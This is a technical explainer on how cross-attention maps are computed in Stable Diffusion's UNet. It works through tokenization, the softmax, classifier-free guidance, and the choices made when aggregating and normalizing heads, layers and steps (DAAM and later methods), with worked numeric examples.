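# Cross-attention maps in text-to-image diffusion models: how they are made and what they show about prompt words

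## How a prompt reaches the image in a UNet diffusion model

A text-to-image diffusion model turns a written prompt into a picture. It starts from random noise and removes the noise in small steps, guided by the prompt. In Stable Diffusion, which Stability AI released openly in 2022, the prompt influences these steps through the network's cross-attention layers. For each position in the unfinished picture, these layers compute a set of weights on the words of the prompt. The weights on a single word, arranged as a grid, form a heat map called a cross-attention map.

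*Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control* (Hertz, Mokady and colleagues, 2022) plots cross-attention maps for a picture of a bear and a bird. The positions that make up the bear have high weights on the word "bear". The map may show where the word affected the image, but the weights come from the middle of a long computation. The text encoder has already mixed information from different words by then, and much more mixing follows. This section therefore follows one prompt from end to end.

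This section covers Stable Diffusion 1 and 2. Their denoising network is a UNet, which shrinks the image representation in stages and then enlarges it again. Newer models such as Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX combine text and image differently.

### From five words to 77 vectors

A tokenizer first splits the prompt into tokens from a fixed vocabulary of about 49,000 entries. A common word is usually one token, while a rare one may take several. The prompt "a man riding a bicycle", the worked example in *STEDiff* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), becomes five tokens. The tokenizer adds a start token (SOS or SOT) before them and an end token (EOS or EOT) after them, then pads the sequence to a fixed length of 77, which takes 70 padding positions for this prompt. Stable Diffusion 1 pads with more copies of the end token, but *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings*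 (Kim and No, 2026) points out that Stable Diffusion 2.1 uses different padding.

The 77 tokens then go through the text encoder of CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI trained on captioned images so that a picture and its caption get similar vectors. The encoder outputs one vector for each position, and the UNet receives the prompt only as these 77 vectors.

CLIP's text encoder is causal, meaning that the vector at each position can draw only on that token and the ones before it. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced CLIP, says the causal mask was kept so that the encoder could still start from a pretrained language model or take on language modelling as a second training goal. Stable Diffusion inherited the mask, which leads to some odd results when its cross-attention maps are read word by word.

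The start token has nothing before it, so its vector is the same for every prompt. The vector for "man" draws only on "a man", so it is identical to the vector for "man" in "a man walking a dog". The vector for "bicycle" can also include information about the man and the riding. The end token comes after every word, so its vector can carry information about the whole prompt. CLIP's training encourages this most for the end token, because it compares only that token's vector with the picture. Yu, Luo and colleagues (2024) note in *Uncovering the Text Embedding in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* that the encoder does not exclude padding from its computation, so the padding vectors also pick up content from the words before them.

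These trailing vectors can determine much of the image. Zhang and colleagues found that a single end token, without the word vectors, was enough to produce an image similar to the one from the full prompt. Kim and No ran a related test on 458 prompts for which Stable Diffusion 1.4 reproduces a training image. When they set all the word vectors to zero, the resulting images had an average copy-detection score of 0.42 against the original outputs, where they count anything above 0.5 as a copy. When they instead kept the start and word vectors and zeroed the rest, the score fell to 0.04 and the images degraded badly.

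Memorized prompts are an unusual sample, though, and other results seem to point the other way. Yu and colleagues report that blocking the word vectors changed the image a great deal, while blocking an equal number of padding vectors hardly mattered. *Padding Tone* (2025), a study of padding in six models, found that Stable Diffusion 2 barely uses it. These results conflict with the earlier ones less than they seem to. If a prompt leaves 70 near-copies of one vector, deleting five of them removes very little, so blocking equal numbers doesn't test the joint effect of all 70. And going by Kim and No's account of the related version 2.1, Stable Diffusion 2 no longer uses end tokens as padding. It seems safe to say that the end tokens can carry the whole prompt, and that how much the image depends on them varies with the model and the prompt.

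Kim and No conclude more generally that a token's importance before encoding does not carry over to its vector after encoding. This applies to every map. For example, changing the word "man" in the text changes the vector at its position and every vector after it, but a map for "man" shows attention only to the vector at its position.

### From noise to picture

Stable Diffusion denoises a compressed version of the picture, called the latent, rather than its pixels. It follows the design that Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues described in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021). They first trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses pictures and restores them, and then ran the diffusion process on the latents to save computation. The latent for a 512 × 512 pixel picture is a 64 × 64 grid with four numbers at each position.

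Generation begins with a latent of random noise, determined by a number called the seed. At each denoising step, the UNet takes the current latent, the step number and the 77 text vectors, and predicts the noise in the latent. A sampling rule then removes part of that noise. An image typically takes 25 to 50 steps. After the last step, the autoencoder's decoder turns the latent into pixels in a single pass.

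Image positions read from the 77 text vectors but never change them. The decoder doesn't receive the prompt, so in these models the prompt affects the image only through the UNet's cross-attention layers. This is the best argument for looking at the cross-attention maps.

### Inside a cross-attention layer

A UNet consists mostly of convolutions, operations that compute each position's new features from its near neighbours. It also has attention layers at several stages. For example, an attention layer that works on a 16 × 16 grid has 256 image positions, each with a vector of features. The layer multiplies each position's features by a learned matrix to get a query. It multiplies each of the 77 text vectors by two other learned matrices to get a key and a value for each token. The layer uses the queries and keys only for comparison, and the values contain the information it passes to the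 image.

Stack the queries into a matrix Q, the keys into K and the values into V. The attention weights are

M = softmax(QKᵀ / √d)

where d is the length of a query or key. The product QKᵀ holds one score for every pairing of a position with a token, and the score is high when the query and the key point in similar directions. Dividing by √d keeps the scores from growing with the length of the vectors. The softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total for that position, so that its weights are all positive and sum to 1.

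In this example M has 256 rows, one for each image position, and 77 columns, one for each token. Each row shows how a position divides its weight of 1 among the 77 tokens. A column therefore holds the weight that every position gives to one token, and reshaping it into a 16 × 16 grid produces a token map.

The softmax works along rows, although people usually look at columns. A token's weight at a position therefore depends on the scores of the other tokens there. For example, with only three tokens, scores of 4 for the start token, 2 for "bird" and 1 for "blue" would give weights of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Without the start token, the weight on "bird" would rise to 0.73, even though neither the position's query nor the key for "bird" had changed. The ratio between "bird" and "blue" would stay at about 2.7 to 1. A faint map can therefore mean that the token matches poorly or that another token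 scores much higher. In Stable Diffusion there is always such a higher-scoring token, since the start token takes most of the weight.

The softmax gives every token in the prompt a weight above zero, so every token has a map, including tokens for things that are not in the picture.

The layer computes the product MV, which gives each image position an average of the 77 value vectors, with that position's row of M as the weights. Several heads do this in parallel, each with its own projections and its own M. The layer joins their outputs, passes them through one more learned matrix and adds the result to the existing features at each position, so the text adjusts those features rather than replacing them.

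A word's contribution also spreads beyond the image position where it enters. *Towards Understanding the Working Mechanism of Text-to-Image Diffusion Model* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes the UNet as a stack of blocks, each with a convolutional module, a self-attention module and a cross-attention module, in that order. Self-attention uses the same arithmetic as cross-attention, except that the keys and values, like the queries, come from image positions, so any position can take in features from any other. The convolutions and self-attention in the next block, and in every later denoising step, can therefore carry whatever the word "bicycle" adds in the lower left corner to other parts of the image. The cross-attention map shows where the text entered but not where its contribution went afterwards.

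### Running the network twice

There is one more complication between the weights and the picture. At each step, Stable Diffusion normally runs the UNet once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt, and exaggerates the difference. This is classifier-free guidance, a technique from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, who trained a model with and without its condition and combined the two estimates. With ε for the predicted noise, the rule is

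ε = ε(empty) + w · (ε(prompt) − ε(empty))

A guidance scale w of 1 leaves the UNet's prediction for the prompt unchanged. A scale of 7.5, a common setting, multiplies the difference between the predictions with and without the prompt by 7.5. The UNet can handle an empty prompt because some of its training was done without text. CompVis, which published the version 1 checkpoints, lists versions 1.3 and 1.4 as trained with the text dropped 10% of the time.

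Classifier-free guidance uses two predictions at each step, one with the prompt and one with an empty prompt, so each step produces two sets of attention weights. *Stable Diffusion Deep Dive*, a teaching notebook, walks through the usual implementation, in which the code duplicates the latent, sends both copies through the UNet together and then splits the predictions. Word maps have to come from the run with the prompt, because the other run's weights are spread over only a start token and padding. But the image follows the amplified difference between the two predictions, which the weights from one run cannot show. A word's map can be bright at a spot where the predictions agree and guidance has nothing to amplify.

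### What a map might be evidence for

Someone who points at a bright patch in the map for "bicycle" may have any of three claims in mind.

The weakest claim is that, at these positions, the queries match the key for "bicycle" well compared with the other keys. This follows from the formula, so it is true as long as the software recorded the weights correctly.

A localization claim is that the bicycle in the finished picture is where the map is bright. This could easily be false, and checking it requires evidence from outside the attention layer, such as a hand-drawn outline of the bicycle.

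A token has causal influence on part of an image if it is responsible for what appears there. Testing this takes a second run with the same seed, in which the token is changed or removed and everything else stays fixed. Removing the word from the text alters all the later vectors, whereas removing only the vector at the word's position leaves the meaning that later vectors have picked up from it. When Yu and colleagues masked single vectors in this second way, the overall content of the image survived except when they masked the start token.

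These claims are easy to confuse, even in careful work. *What the DAAM* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) introduced the standard way of building word maps. Tang and colleagues ask how an input word influences parts of a generated image, which is a causal question. But their maps add up attention weights, which measure how well a word matches each image location, and their main quantitative test measures localization by comparing the maps with hand-drawn object outlines.

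Yi and colleagues encoded "A blue bird" and "A brown chair" separately, then generated an image from the word vectors of the bird prompt followed by the end tokens of the chair prompt. The image showed a chair, although some information from the word vectors still came through. Across 1,000 such pairs of prompts, the images were more likely to fit the prompt that had supplied the end tokens, especially in shape. The image with the chair still has a map for "bird", because every token has one, and the map's brightest positions are those that give "bird" the most weight, but there is no bird in the image for it to locate. The token most responsible for the chair is an end token, so a reader could not tell from the token's name on a heat map that it was connected to the chair.

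## Turning recorded attention into a map for one word

Each token map comes from one head at one denoising step. Stable Diffusion 1 has 128 cross-attention heads, so a 50-step run produces 6,400 token maps for the word "bicycle", in four sizes. The single heat map that people usually see for a word combines these maps.

Hertz and colleagues were the first to show combined maps of this kind. Their figure of a bear and a bird, generated with Google's Imagen model, shows one averaged map for each word of the prompt. They averaged only for the figure, and their editing method keeps the heads separate. Tang and colleagues posted their paper later in 2022 and published it in 2023 at ACL, a computational linguistics conference. Their work focuses on the combined map, and their method, diffusion attentive attribution maps (DAAM), produces one global map per word for the whole run.

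To make a map for one word, you record the weights in every cross-attention layer, keep those from the run with the prompt, and pick out the columns for the word's tokens. You then arrange each column as a grid, enlarge the grids to the size of the image, and add them up. Finally, you either colour the result or cut it off at a threshold. Most of these steps are simple arithmetic, but several involve choices that change how the map looks.

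### Getting hold of the weights

A cross-attention layer discards the weight matrix M right after using it. To record M, someone has to change the layer's code to save a copy first.

Copying M was easy in 2022, when the usual code built it as an ordinary array. In 2023, PyTorch, the software library that most Stable Diffusion code runs on, added fused attention in version 2.0. Fused attention computes the layer's output from queries, keys and values in a single operation. FlashAttention, one of the methods behind it, works through small blocks of scores in the processor's fastest memory. It keeps running totals for the softmax, adds each block's share to the output and discards the scores. This saves time and memory, but it never produces a complete M that could be copied.

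PyTorch's fused function originally had an option to return the weights too. The developers removed it before the 2.0 release, in a change titled *Update SDPA API and make function Public*, so the function now returns only the output.

*Accelerated Diffusers with PyTorch 2.0* (PyTorch, 2023) describes how this reached Diffusers, a popular library for running these models. Diffusers keeps its attention code in interchangeable parts called processors. Hugging Face's *Attention Processor*, a page of the library's documentation, lists a plain processor and a fused one, which is the default under PyTorch 2.0. Anyone who wants the weights has to call `set_attn_processor` to replace the fused processor with one that builds M explicitly. The arithmetic is the same apart from rounding, so the picture should hardly change.

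Replacing fused attention makes generation slower. In PyTorch's benchmarks, fused attention gave a speedup of about 50% on an A100 graphics processor at full precision, and of 20 to 28% on most of the processors tested at half precision. Most of that speedup should remain if the replacement covers only the cross-attention layers. The self-attention layers can stay fused because a word map doesn't use their weights, and they have far more weights to compute. On a 64 × 64 grid, one self-attention head has 4,096 × 4,096 weights, or about 16.8 million, while one cross-attention head has 4,096 × 77, or about 315,000.

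According to PyTorch's *MultiheadAttention*, the library's ready-made attention layer returns weights by default, but averages them over the heads first. People who write their own models with this layer have to switch the averaging off to look at single heads.

Tang and colleagues have released code that records the attention. The user runs the model inside a block named `trace`, asks for the global heat map, and then asks for the map of one word, such as "dog", to lay over the picture. The code also works with Stable Diffusion XL, a larger UNet model.

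### How much data a run produces

Stable Diffusion 1 has 16 cross-attention layers with eight heads each. For a 512 × 512 image, the UNet has two cross-attention layers on the way down and three on the way back up at each of the grid sizes 64 × 64, 32 × 32 and 16 × 16. The remaining layer is at the bottom, on an 8 × 8 grid.

| Grid | Layers | Heads | Pixels covered by one cell | Weights per step |
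|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 5 | 40 | 8 × 8 | 12,615,680 |
| 32 × 32 | 5 | 40 | 16 × 16 | 3,153,920 |
| 16 × 16 | 5 | 40 | 32 × 32 | 788,480 |
| 8 × 8 | 1 | 8 | 64 × 64 | 39,424 |

The last column multiplies the number of heads by the number of positions and by the 77 tokens. It adds up to 16,597,504 weights per step, or about 830 million over 50 steps, while the finished picture has only 786,432 numbers. At two bytes each, the weights for all 50 steps take up 1.7 gigabytes. Recording the run with the empty prompt as well would double that.

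Making a DAAM map doesn't require storing all of these weights. The map is a sum, so the code can add each new set of weights to a running total and discard the originals. Keeping one total for each token at each position in each grid size takes 5,440 positions times 77 tokens, or 418,880 numbers, about 2,000 times fewer than storing every weight. The code can also wait until the end of the run to enlarge the grids, because the usual methods of enlargement are linear, so adding two maps and enlarging the result gives the same answer as enlarging both and then adding. But the totals can't be separated into the original weights, so checking later what one head did at step 10 means running the model again with the same seed.

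### Finding the word

With classifier-free guidance on, the usual code puts the empty prompt first in each batch, so the attention weights for the real prompt are in the second half. Scripts often stack the heads along the same dimension, which then has 16 entries, eight for the empty prompt followed by eight for the real one. With guidance off, the model processes only the real prompt, and the dimension has eight entries. A script that always drops the first half then loses four of the eight heads without an error message.

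The next step is to find the word's position among the 77 tokens. In "a man riding a bicycle", the start token has position 0, the first "a" has position 1, "man" has 2 and "bicycle" has 5. Someone who forgets the start token and counts the words from 0 will look up "bicycle" at position 4 and get the map of the second "a". The mistake is easy to miss because that map may look reasonable. A word that occurs twice has two maps, which can differ because the text encoder gives each occurrence a different vector.

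When a word takes several tokens, each token has its own column, and making one map for the word means merging these columns. Adding them gives the total share of each position's attention that goes to the word. Averaging them gives the same pattern, with every value divided by the number of tokens. The choice makes no difference if the software later scales the map to its own maximum. Otherwise, it affects comparisons of strength between words, because averaging makes a word with more tokens look weaker than a word with fewer tokens and the same total. Hertz and colleagues face a similar problem when they swap one word for another with a different number of tokens, and they average or duplicate maps to make the numbers match.

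Merging can also hide differences between the pieces' maps. CLIP's text encoder is causal, so the vector for the first piece of a word contains nothing about the rest of the word. If two rare words begin with the same piece and follow the same text, the keys for that piece are identical. The last piece is the first one whose vector can reflect the whole word, and its map may look different from the others.

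The column for a token is a flat list of weights, with 4,096 in the largest layers. The UNet's code lists positions row by row from the top left, so the first 64 weights form the top row of the grid and the next 64 form the second. For a square picture, the side of the grid is the square root of the list's length. A picture of 768 × 512 pixels has a latent of 96 × 64, which gives a list of 6,144 weights. Grids of other shapes can also hold 6,144 weights, so the code needs the actual width.

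### Enlarging and adding the grids

The procedure now has thousands of small grids for one word, in four sizes. Tang and colleagues enlarge each of them to the size of the image and add them up. With k for the word, their first formula is

Dₖ(x, y) = Σᵢ Σⱼ Σₗ [ F↓ᵢⱼₗₖ(x, y) + F↑ᵢⱼₗₖ(x, y) ]

F is an enlarged token map and D is the finished word map. The sums run over the layers i, the denoising steps j and the heads l. The arrow ↓ marks the half of the UNet that shrinks the image representation, and ↑ marks the half that enlarges it. Every map counts equally, whichever head and step it came from. Some software takes the mean instead of the sum, which divides the map by a constant and leaves its pattern unchanged.

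The second formula turns the map into a mask, in which each point is either in or out:

Bₖ(x, y) = 1 if Dₖ(x, y) ≥ τ · max Dₖ, and 0 otherwise

The threshold τ is between 0 and 1, and max Dₖ is the highest value in that word's map. With τ = 0.4, the mask keeps every point whose value is at least 40% of that maximum. Tang and colleagues tried 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, and the masks made with 0.4 matched hand-drawn outlines best in most of their comparisons, by small margins.

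A tiny case shows how the two formulas work. Suppose that a word has only two token maps, one on a 2 × 2 grid and one on a 4 × 4 grid. (The weights are much higher than real ones, to keep the sums simple.)

```
coarse map        fine map
0.1  0.4          0.1  0.1  0.2  0.1
0.1  0.2          0.1  0.2  0.6  0.3
                  0.1  0.1  0.5  0.1
                  0.1  0.1  0.1  0.1
```

The simplest way to enlarge the coarse map is to copy each cell into a 2 × 2 block. Adding the fine map then gives the word map on the right.

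```
coarse map, enlarged        sum
0.1  0.1  0.4  0.4          0.2  0.2  0.6  0.5
0.1  0.1  0.4  0.4          0.2  0.3  1.0  0.7
0.1  0.1  0.2  0.2          0.2  0.2  0.7  0.3
0.1  0.1  0.2  0.2          0.2  0.2  0.3  0.3
```

The maximum is 1.0, so with τ = 0.4 the threshold is 0.4, and five cells pass.

```
0  0  1  1
0  0  1  1
0  0  1  0
0  0  0  0
```

On its own, the fine map has a maximum of 0.6 and a threshold of 0.24, which only three cells reach: those with 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3. The two cells in the top row of the combined mask are there because the coarse map gives all four cells in the upper right quarter the same value, 0.4. The same thing happens on a larger scale in a real word map. In Stable Diffusion 1, the five 64 × 64 layers produce three quarters of the recorded weights, but the other 11 layers supply more than two thirds of the maps in the sum, and each of their cells covers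 at least 16 × 16 pixels.

The method of enlargement determines how much the coarse maps contribute to the sum. In the first version of their paper, Tang and colleagues divided each coarse value evenly among the new cells instead of copying it into each one, so that each map kept its total. In the example, the coarse values of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.2 would then add only 0.025, 0.1 and 0.05 to each cell. The maximum of the sum would be 0.7 and the threshold 0.28. The top right cell, now at 0.2, would drop out of the mask, leaving four cells instead of five. When an 8 × 8 map is enlarged to 64 × 64, this version divides each value by 64, so the coarsest layer adds almost nothing. The published version, also called DAAM, uses bicubic enlargement, which keeps values at their original level and so gives the coarse layers much more weight.

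The mask also depends heavily on the map's highest value. Suppose one head gives this word a very high weight in the bottom left corner, which raises the sum there to 2.0. The threshold rises to 0.8, and the mask shrinks to that corner and the cell with 1.0. Four of the five original cells disappear, although their values have not changed.

### Detail that enlargement adds

Copying cells makes a blocky map that shows how coarse the data are, but most software uses a smoother method. PyTorch's *Source code for torch.nn.modules.upsampling* includes an example with a 2 × 2 grid whose top row is 1, 2. Enlarging the grid to 4 × 4 by copying gives a top row of 1, 1, 2, 2. Bilinear enlargement, which blends neighbouring cells, gives 1, 1.25, 1.75, 2, and the two middle values appear nowhere in the original grid.

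DAAM uses bicubic enlargement, which fits a smooth curve through a block of 16 neighbouring cells. The cells at the edge of the block have negative weights, so the curve can overshoot near a sharp peak. The result can even be negative, according to PyTorch's reference page for the usual enlarging function, *torch.nn.functional.interpolate*, which recommends clipping such values before display. Tang and colleagues describe their summed map as positive. The attention weights are positive, but after bicubic enlargement the map is certain to be positive only if the software clips it.

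A finished heat map looks more precise than the attention weights behind it. An 8 × 8 token map has 64 values, which enlargement spreads over 262,144 pixels, and even the finest layers have only one value for every 64 pixels. A smooth patch of colour laid over a picture of a bicycle may seem to follow the curve of a wheel, but the weights can't locate an edge more finely than an 8 × 8 pixel square. Plotting the map again with each value copied across its whole cell, instead of smoothed, can help show whether a fine feature is real.

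### Scaling each map to its own maximum

Plotting software normally gives the highest value in a map the brightest colour, whatever that value is. This is almost unavoidable for word maps, because their values are so small that nearly every map would be black on a colour scale from 0 to 1. *Cross Attention Probabilities in SD 1.4 of start of sentence token*, a post on the Hugging Face forum, reports the weights in several layers and heads, averaged over the image positions. The start token mostly had between 0.9 and 0.99 of the weight. The other 76 tokens share the rest, and if they shared 0.1 equally, each would have about 0.0013.

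Scaling each map by its own maximum hides how much attention the word received. Suppose that the weights on "bicycle" run from 0.01 to 0.05 and those on a comma from 0.0002 to 0.001. After scaling, both maps run from 0.2 to 1 and look equally strong, although "bicycle" has 50 times the weight. Tang and colleagues scaled every map separately because they were interested in where each word's attention falls, and they note in the caption to a set of example maps that the absolute values for the comma in one of them are weak.

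Another common method subtracts the minimum before dividing, so that every map runs from 0 to 1. This can give a nearly even map strong contrast. If the weights on a comma range only from 0.0009 to 0.0010, dividing by the maximum gives values from 0.9 to 1, an almost uniform colour. Subtracting the minimum first stretches this difference over the whole colour scale. A word for something that isn't in the picture gets a point of full brightness in the same way.

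Thresholding has the same weakness, because τ is a fraction of each map's own maximum. In the first version of their paper, Tang and colleagues generated 500 images from captions in COCO, a large collection of captioned photographs, and measured how much of the image each token's mask covered at τ = 0.4. Masks for punctuation and coordinating conjunctions such as "and" covered 37 to 44% on average, those for numerals and determiners such as "the" covered 16 to 19%, and those for the other parts of speech covered 28 to 32%. Tang and colleagues concluded that punctuation and conjunctions influence the image most.

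A mask's coverage measures how evenly a token's attention is spread, not how much attention the token gets. A token with a weight of 0.001 at every position has a flat map, so its mask covers the whole image at any τ. A token with a weight of 0.05 on a tenth of the image and 0.01 elsewhere has at least ten times as much weight at every position, yet its mask covers only 10%. If punctuation marks get a little attention almost everywhere, that would explain both the faint comma and the large masks for punctuation. Tang and colleagues read the small masks for numerals as a sign that the model pays little attention to numbers, but coverage doesn't support that conclusion.

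### Comparing two words

The obvious remedy is to put all the words of a prompt on one colour scale, leaving out the start token, and to print the actual values next to it. This works for comparing how strong the attention to each word is, but less well for deciding which of two words a position belongs to. *Making Training-Free Diffusion Segmentors Scale with the Generative Power* (Meng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem. It uses cross-attention maps to divide a picture into labelled regions, giving each position the word with the highest value there. In one of its examples, the lowest value for "cat" anywhere in the picture is almost as high as the highest value for "grass", so with raw values nearly the whole lawn would be labelled "cat".

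Earlier methods dealt with this by scaling each word's map from 0 to 1 before comparing. Meng and colleagues point out that this brings in a different error. Scaling a map compares the values of one word at different positions, and those values depend on how much weight the start token has at each position. Some invented numbers show the effect:

| Position | Start token | "cat" | "grass" | "grass" as a share of the two words |
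|---|---|---|---|---|
| on the cat's face | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| on the lawn | 0.97 | 0.008 | 0.022 | 0.73 |

The raw weight on "grass" is higher on the cat's face than on the lawn, because the start token gets slightly less weight on the face, which leaves more than three times as much for the words as on the lawn. Rescaling the "grass" map to a range of 0 to 1 keeps this order, so the face stays brighter than the lawn.

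Meng and colleagues correct for it by working position by position first. They drop the start token, the padding and words with little content, such as "of", and divide each remaining weight by the sum of the remaining weights at that position. In the table this gives "grass" 0.30 on the face and 0.73 on the lawn, the order one would expect. Only then do they scale each word's map with the formula

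A″ = (A′ − min A′) / (max A′ − min A′)

where A′ is the map after the first correction, and the minimum and maximum are over all positions for that word.

The corrected map shows only a word's share of the attention among the words that someone chose to keep, so adding "fence" to the list lowers the values for "cat" and "grass" wherever "fence" has weight. If the list has only one word, its share is 1 at every position and the map is uniform. Because the first correction removes the total weight on the chosen words, the map also doesn't show whether they together receive 10% of the attention at a position or 1%.

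## Choosing which heads, layers and steps to include

DAAM gives every token map in a run the same weight. Other methods use only the maps from one grid size, a quarter of the heads or half of the steps. The layers chosen affect how coarse the combined map is, the heads can determine which of two objects it highlights, and the steps affect whether it shows a rough layout or late detail.

### Layers

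Tang and colleagues tested whether DAAM needs all of its maps by adding up only some of them and measuring how well the resulting masks matched hand-drawn outlines. They added up the maps from the first n denoising steps, raising n from one to the full number, and then did the same with the last n. They repeated both tests with the layers' grid sizes in place of steps. The results suggest that every step and every grid size improved the match.

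This is a good reason to start with everything included, but the test covers only some combinations. Each partial sum starts at one end of the range. With four grid sizes, the test includes the 8 × 8 maps alone and the 64 × 64 maps alone, but never the 16 × 16 maps alone. Tang and colleagues also did not test unequal weights or leaving out heads.

It is common to use only the 16 × 16 maps. *AI-T2I* (Cao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) does so because earlier work found the most semantic information at that size. In Stable Diffusion 1, this keeps 40 of the 128 heads and about 5% of the attention weights. *AI-T2I* uses the maps to separate objects while the model is generating the picture, and a rough position may be enough for that. Outlines need more detail, since one cell of a 16 × 16 map covers 32 × 32 pixels. *FA-Seg* (2025), a method for dividing pictures into labelled regions, uses all four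 grid sizes and first averages the layers within each size. If the four results then count equally, the single 8 × 8 layer contributes a quarter of the final map, compared with a sixteenth in a plain average over all 16 layers.

Maps from layers of the same size can also differ. *Towards Multimodal Understanding via Stable Diffusion as a Task-Aware Feature Extractor* (2025) compares the five 16 × 16 layers on a picture of a tennis court. The map for "people" highlights the person on the court in one layer on the way up, and the people sitting at the side in one layer on the way down. For "racquets", two of the upward layers highlight the racquets, while the other three highlight the net. The upward layers matched the words better overall, but no layer was best for every word.

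If layers differ this much, weighting them equally is unlikely to be best. Meng and colleagues tested several weightings on Pascal VOC, a standard set of photographs with labelled regions. They scored each weighting by mean IoU, the area two masks share divided by the area they cover together, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Weighting | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Stable Diffusion XL |
|---|---|---|
| plain average | 44.3 | 51.1 |
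| layer weights tuned by hand | 51.1 | not tested |
| automatic layer weights | 52.1 | 51.3 |
| automatic head weights | 44.8 | 56.1 |

The automatic layer weights are based on which image positions resemble each other in the UNet's features. A layer gets more weight if its self-attention shows a similar pattern, on the assumption that a layer with useful self-attention also has useful cross-attention. For the automatic head weights, a head gets more weight if its output at a position points in the same direction as the layer's total output there.

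Weighting the layers added about eight points on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and almost nothing on Stable Diffusion XL, while weighting the heads helped mainly on Stable Diffusion XL. A set of weights that works well on one model may therefore do little for another. The results don't contradict Tang and colleagues, because a layer can improve the sum even if it should be weighted less than neighbouring layers.

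### Scoring heads by concept

Heads in the same layer can also respond to different things. In *Cross-Attention Head Position Patterns Can Align with Human Visual Concepts*, Park, Ko and colleagues (2024) developed a way to score how closely each head is tied to a concept such as animals, colour or furniture. They used the language model GPT-4o to list 34 concepts and ten words for each, including "dog", "fish" and "butterfly" for animals.

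They then generated 2,100 images with Stable Diffusion 1, using a wide range of prompts. In every head, at every denoising step, the 34 concepts compete for the head's attention:

1. The program picks one word at random from each concept, such as "dog" for animals, "red" for colour and "sofa" for furniture.
2. It encodes each word separately, drops the start and end tokens, and uses the head's own matrix to turn what remains into keys.
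3. It compares the head's image queries with these keys and applies the softmax, so that each image position divides a weight of 1 among the 34 words.
4. It averages each word's weight over all positions, and the concept with the highest average gets one point for that head.

The competition doesn't affect the image, which the model generates from that image's prompt alone. At 50 steps per image, 2,100 images yield 105,000 points per head. A concept's point totals from the 128 heads form its head relevance vector, a list of 128 numbers. Park and colleagues scale each vector so that its entries average 1.

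The program counts wins instead of adding up the weights because the scale of the scores differs between heads. The average size of a score before the softmax was about eight times as large in the head with the largest scores as in the head with the smallest. The softmax turns large scores into nearly all-or-nothing weights and small ones into nearly equal weights. Adding up the weights would therefore give heads with large scores the most influence on a concept's list, while counting one point per win gives every head the same influence.

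Counting wins also loses information. A narrow win counts as much as a clear one, and some concept always wins, even if the picture contains nothing from the list. Because the program averages over all positions, a word that matches weakly everywhere can beat one that matches strongly in a small area. The result also depends on the list, since adding a concept can reduce the number of wins for the others.

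To test the scores, Park and colleagues disrupted heads one after another by multiplying each head's weights on the prompt words by −2. In one run they started with the heads most relevant to a concept, and in another with the least relevant. In the generated images, a copper object stopped looking like copper after they had disrupted the 11 heads most relevant to materials. When they started with the least relevant heads, they had to disrupt 71 before the copper look disappeared.

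They also measured how well the pictures still matched the concept's word as more heads were disrupted, and took the area between the curves for the two orders. Over six concepts, this area averaged 10.1 for the relevance scores and 0.6 for random orders. But they tested only three random orders, and for materials one of them reached 5.9, close to the relevance scores' 6.6. The evidence is therefore good for the method overall but weaker for some concepts.

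### Making a map from the best heads

Disrupting a head can show that it affects how animals look, but not that its map shows where the animal is. Park, Ko and colleagues (2026) tested the maps directly in *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation*. They generated 100 images with Stable Diffusion 1.4, ten for each of ten animals, from prompts such as "photo of a zebra". They made each animal's map from all 128 heads, as in DAAM, or from only some of them, and compared it with a mask from Grounded-SAM, a program that outlines objects named in words. The table shows the mean IoU, here on a scale of 0 to 1.

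| Heads used | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.4 | Threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| all 128 | 0.749 | 0.754 | 0.626 |
| 20 most relevant to animals | 0.744 | 0.700 | 0.539 |
| 30 most relevant | 0.770 | 0.777 | 0.679 |
| 40 most relevant | 0.767 | 0.741 | 0.632 |
| 30 least relevant | 0.665 | 0.617 | 0.465 |

The 30 most relevant heads did much better than the 30 least relevant, so the relevance scores reflect something about where a head's attention falls. At a threshold of 0.4, the gain over using all 128 heads was small (0.023), and using 20 or 40 heads did worse than using all of them. Park and colleagues chose 30 because it scored best on the same 100 images they used for the comparison with DAAM, which probably inflates the result. A fairer test would choose the number of heads on one set of images and measure the gain on another.

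The test also doesn't separate the effect of a head's concept from the effect of its layer. If most of the 30 best heads are in layers that locate objects well, choosing those layers might work just as well as choosing the heads. A comparison with maps from 30 randomly chosen heads in the same layers would help settle this. The test covers only animals, one per prompt, so it doesn't show whether the method helps with crowded scenes or with words like "striped".

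Selecting heads may be more useful when a word has two meanings. Park and colleagues gave the model the prompt "A mouse and other office objects are on the desk", and it drew both an animal and a computer mouse. The DAAM map for "mouse" highlights both. The map from the 30 heads most relevant to animals highlights only the animal, and the map from the 30 heads most relevant to electronics highlights only the computer mouse.

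All three maps use the same text vector for "mouse", but one head can match it to fur and another to plastic. The summed map hides this difference. But this example is a single picture, and it doesn't show that the animal heads caused the model to draw an animal. Those heads could have been responding to an animal that other parts of the network had already begun to draw. Testing this would take a second run with the same seed and those heads disrupted.

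### Early and late steps

The maps for a word change during a run. *D-Fusion* (2025) describes three stages. In the early steps, the picture has no clear layout yet and the maps locate objects poorly. In the middle steps, they mark each object's position precisely. In the late steps, they move to details such as a cat's face.

Yi and colleagues measured how early the outlines appear. They ran Stable Diffusion 1.5 for 50 steps on 2,600 prompts and averaged each token's map over all layers at every step. They then used an edge detector to turn both the map and the finished picture into line drawings, and compared the two with an F1 score. If P is the share of the map's edge points that are also edges in the picture, and R is the share of the picture's edge points that are also in the map, then

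F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The score approached its final value early in the run. In one example, the maps already had recognizable shapes after about ten of the 50 steps.

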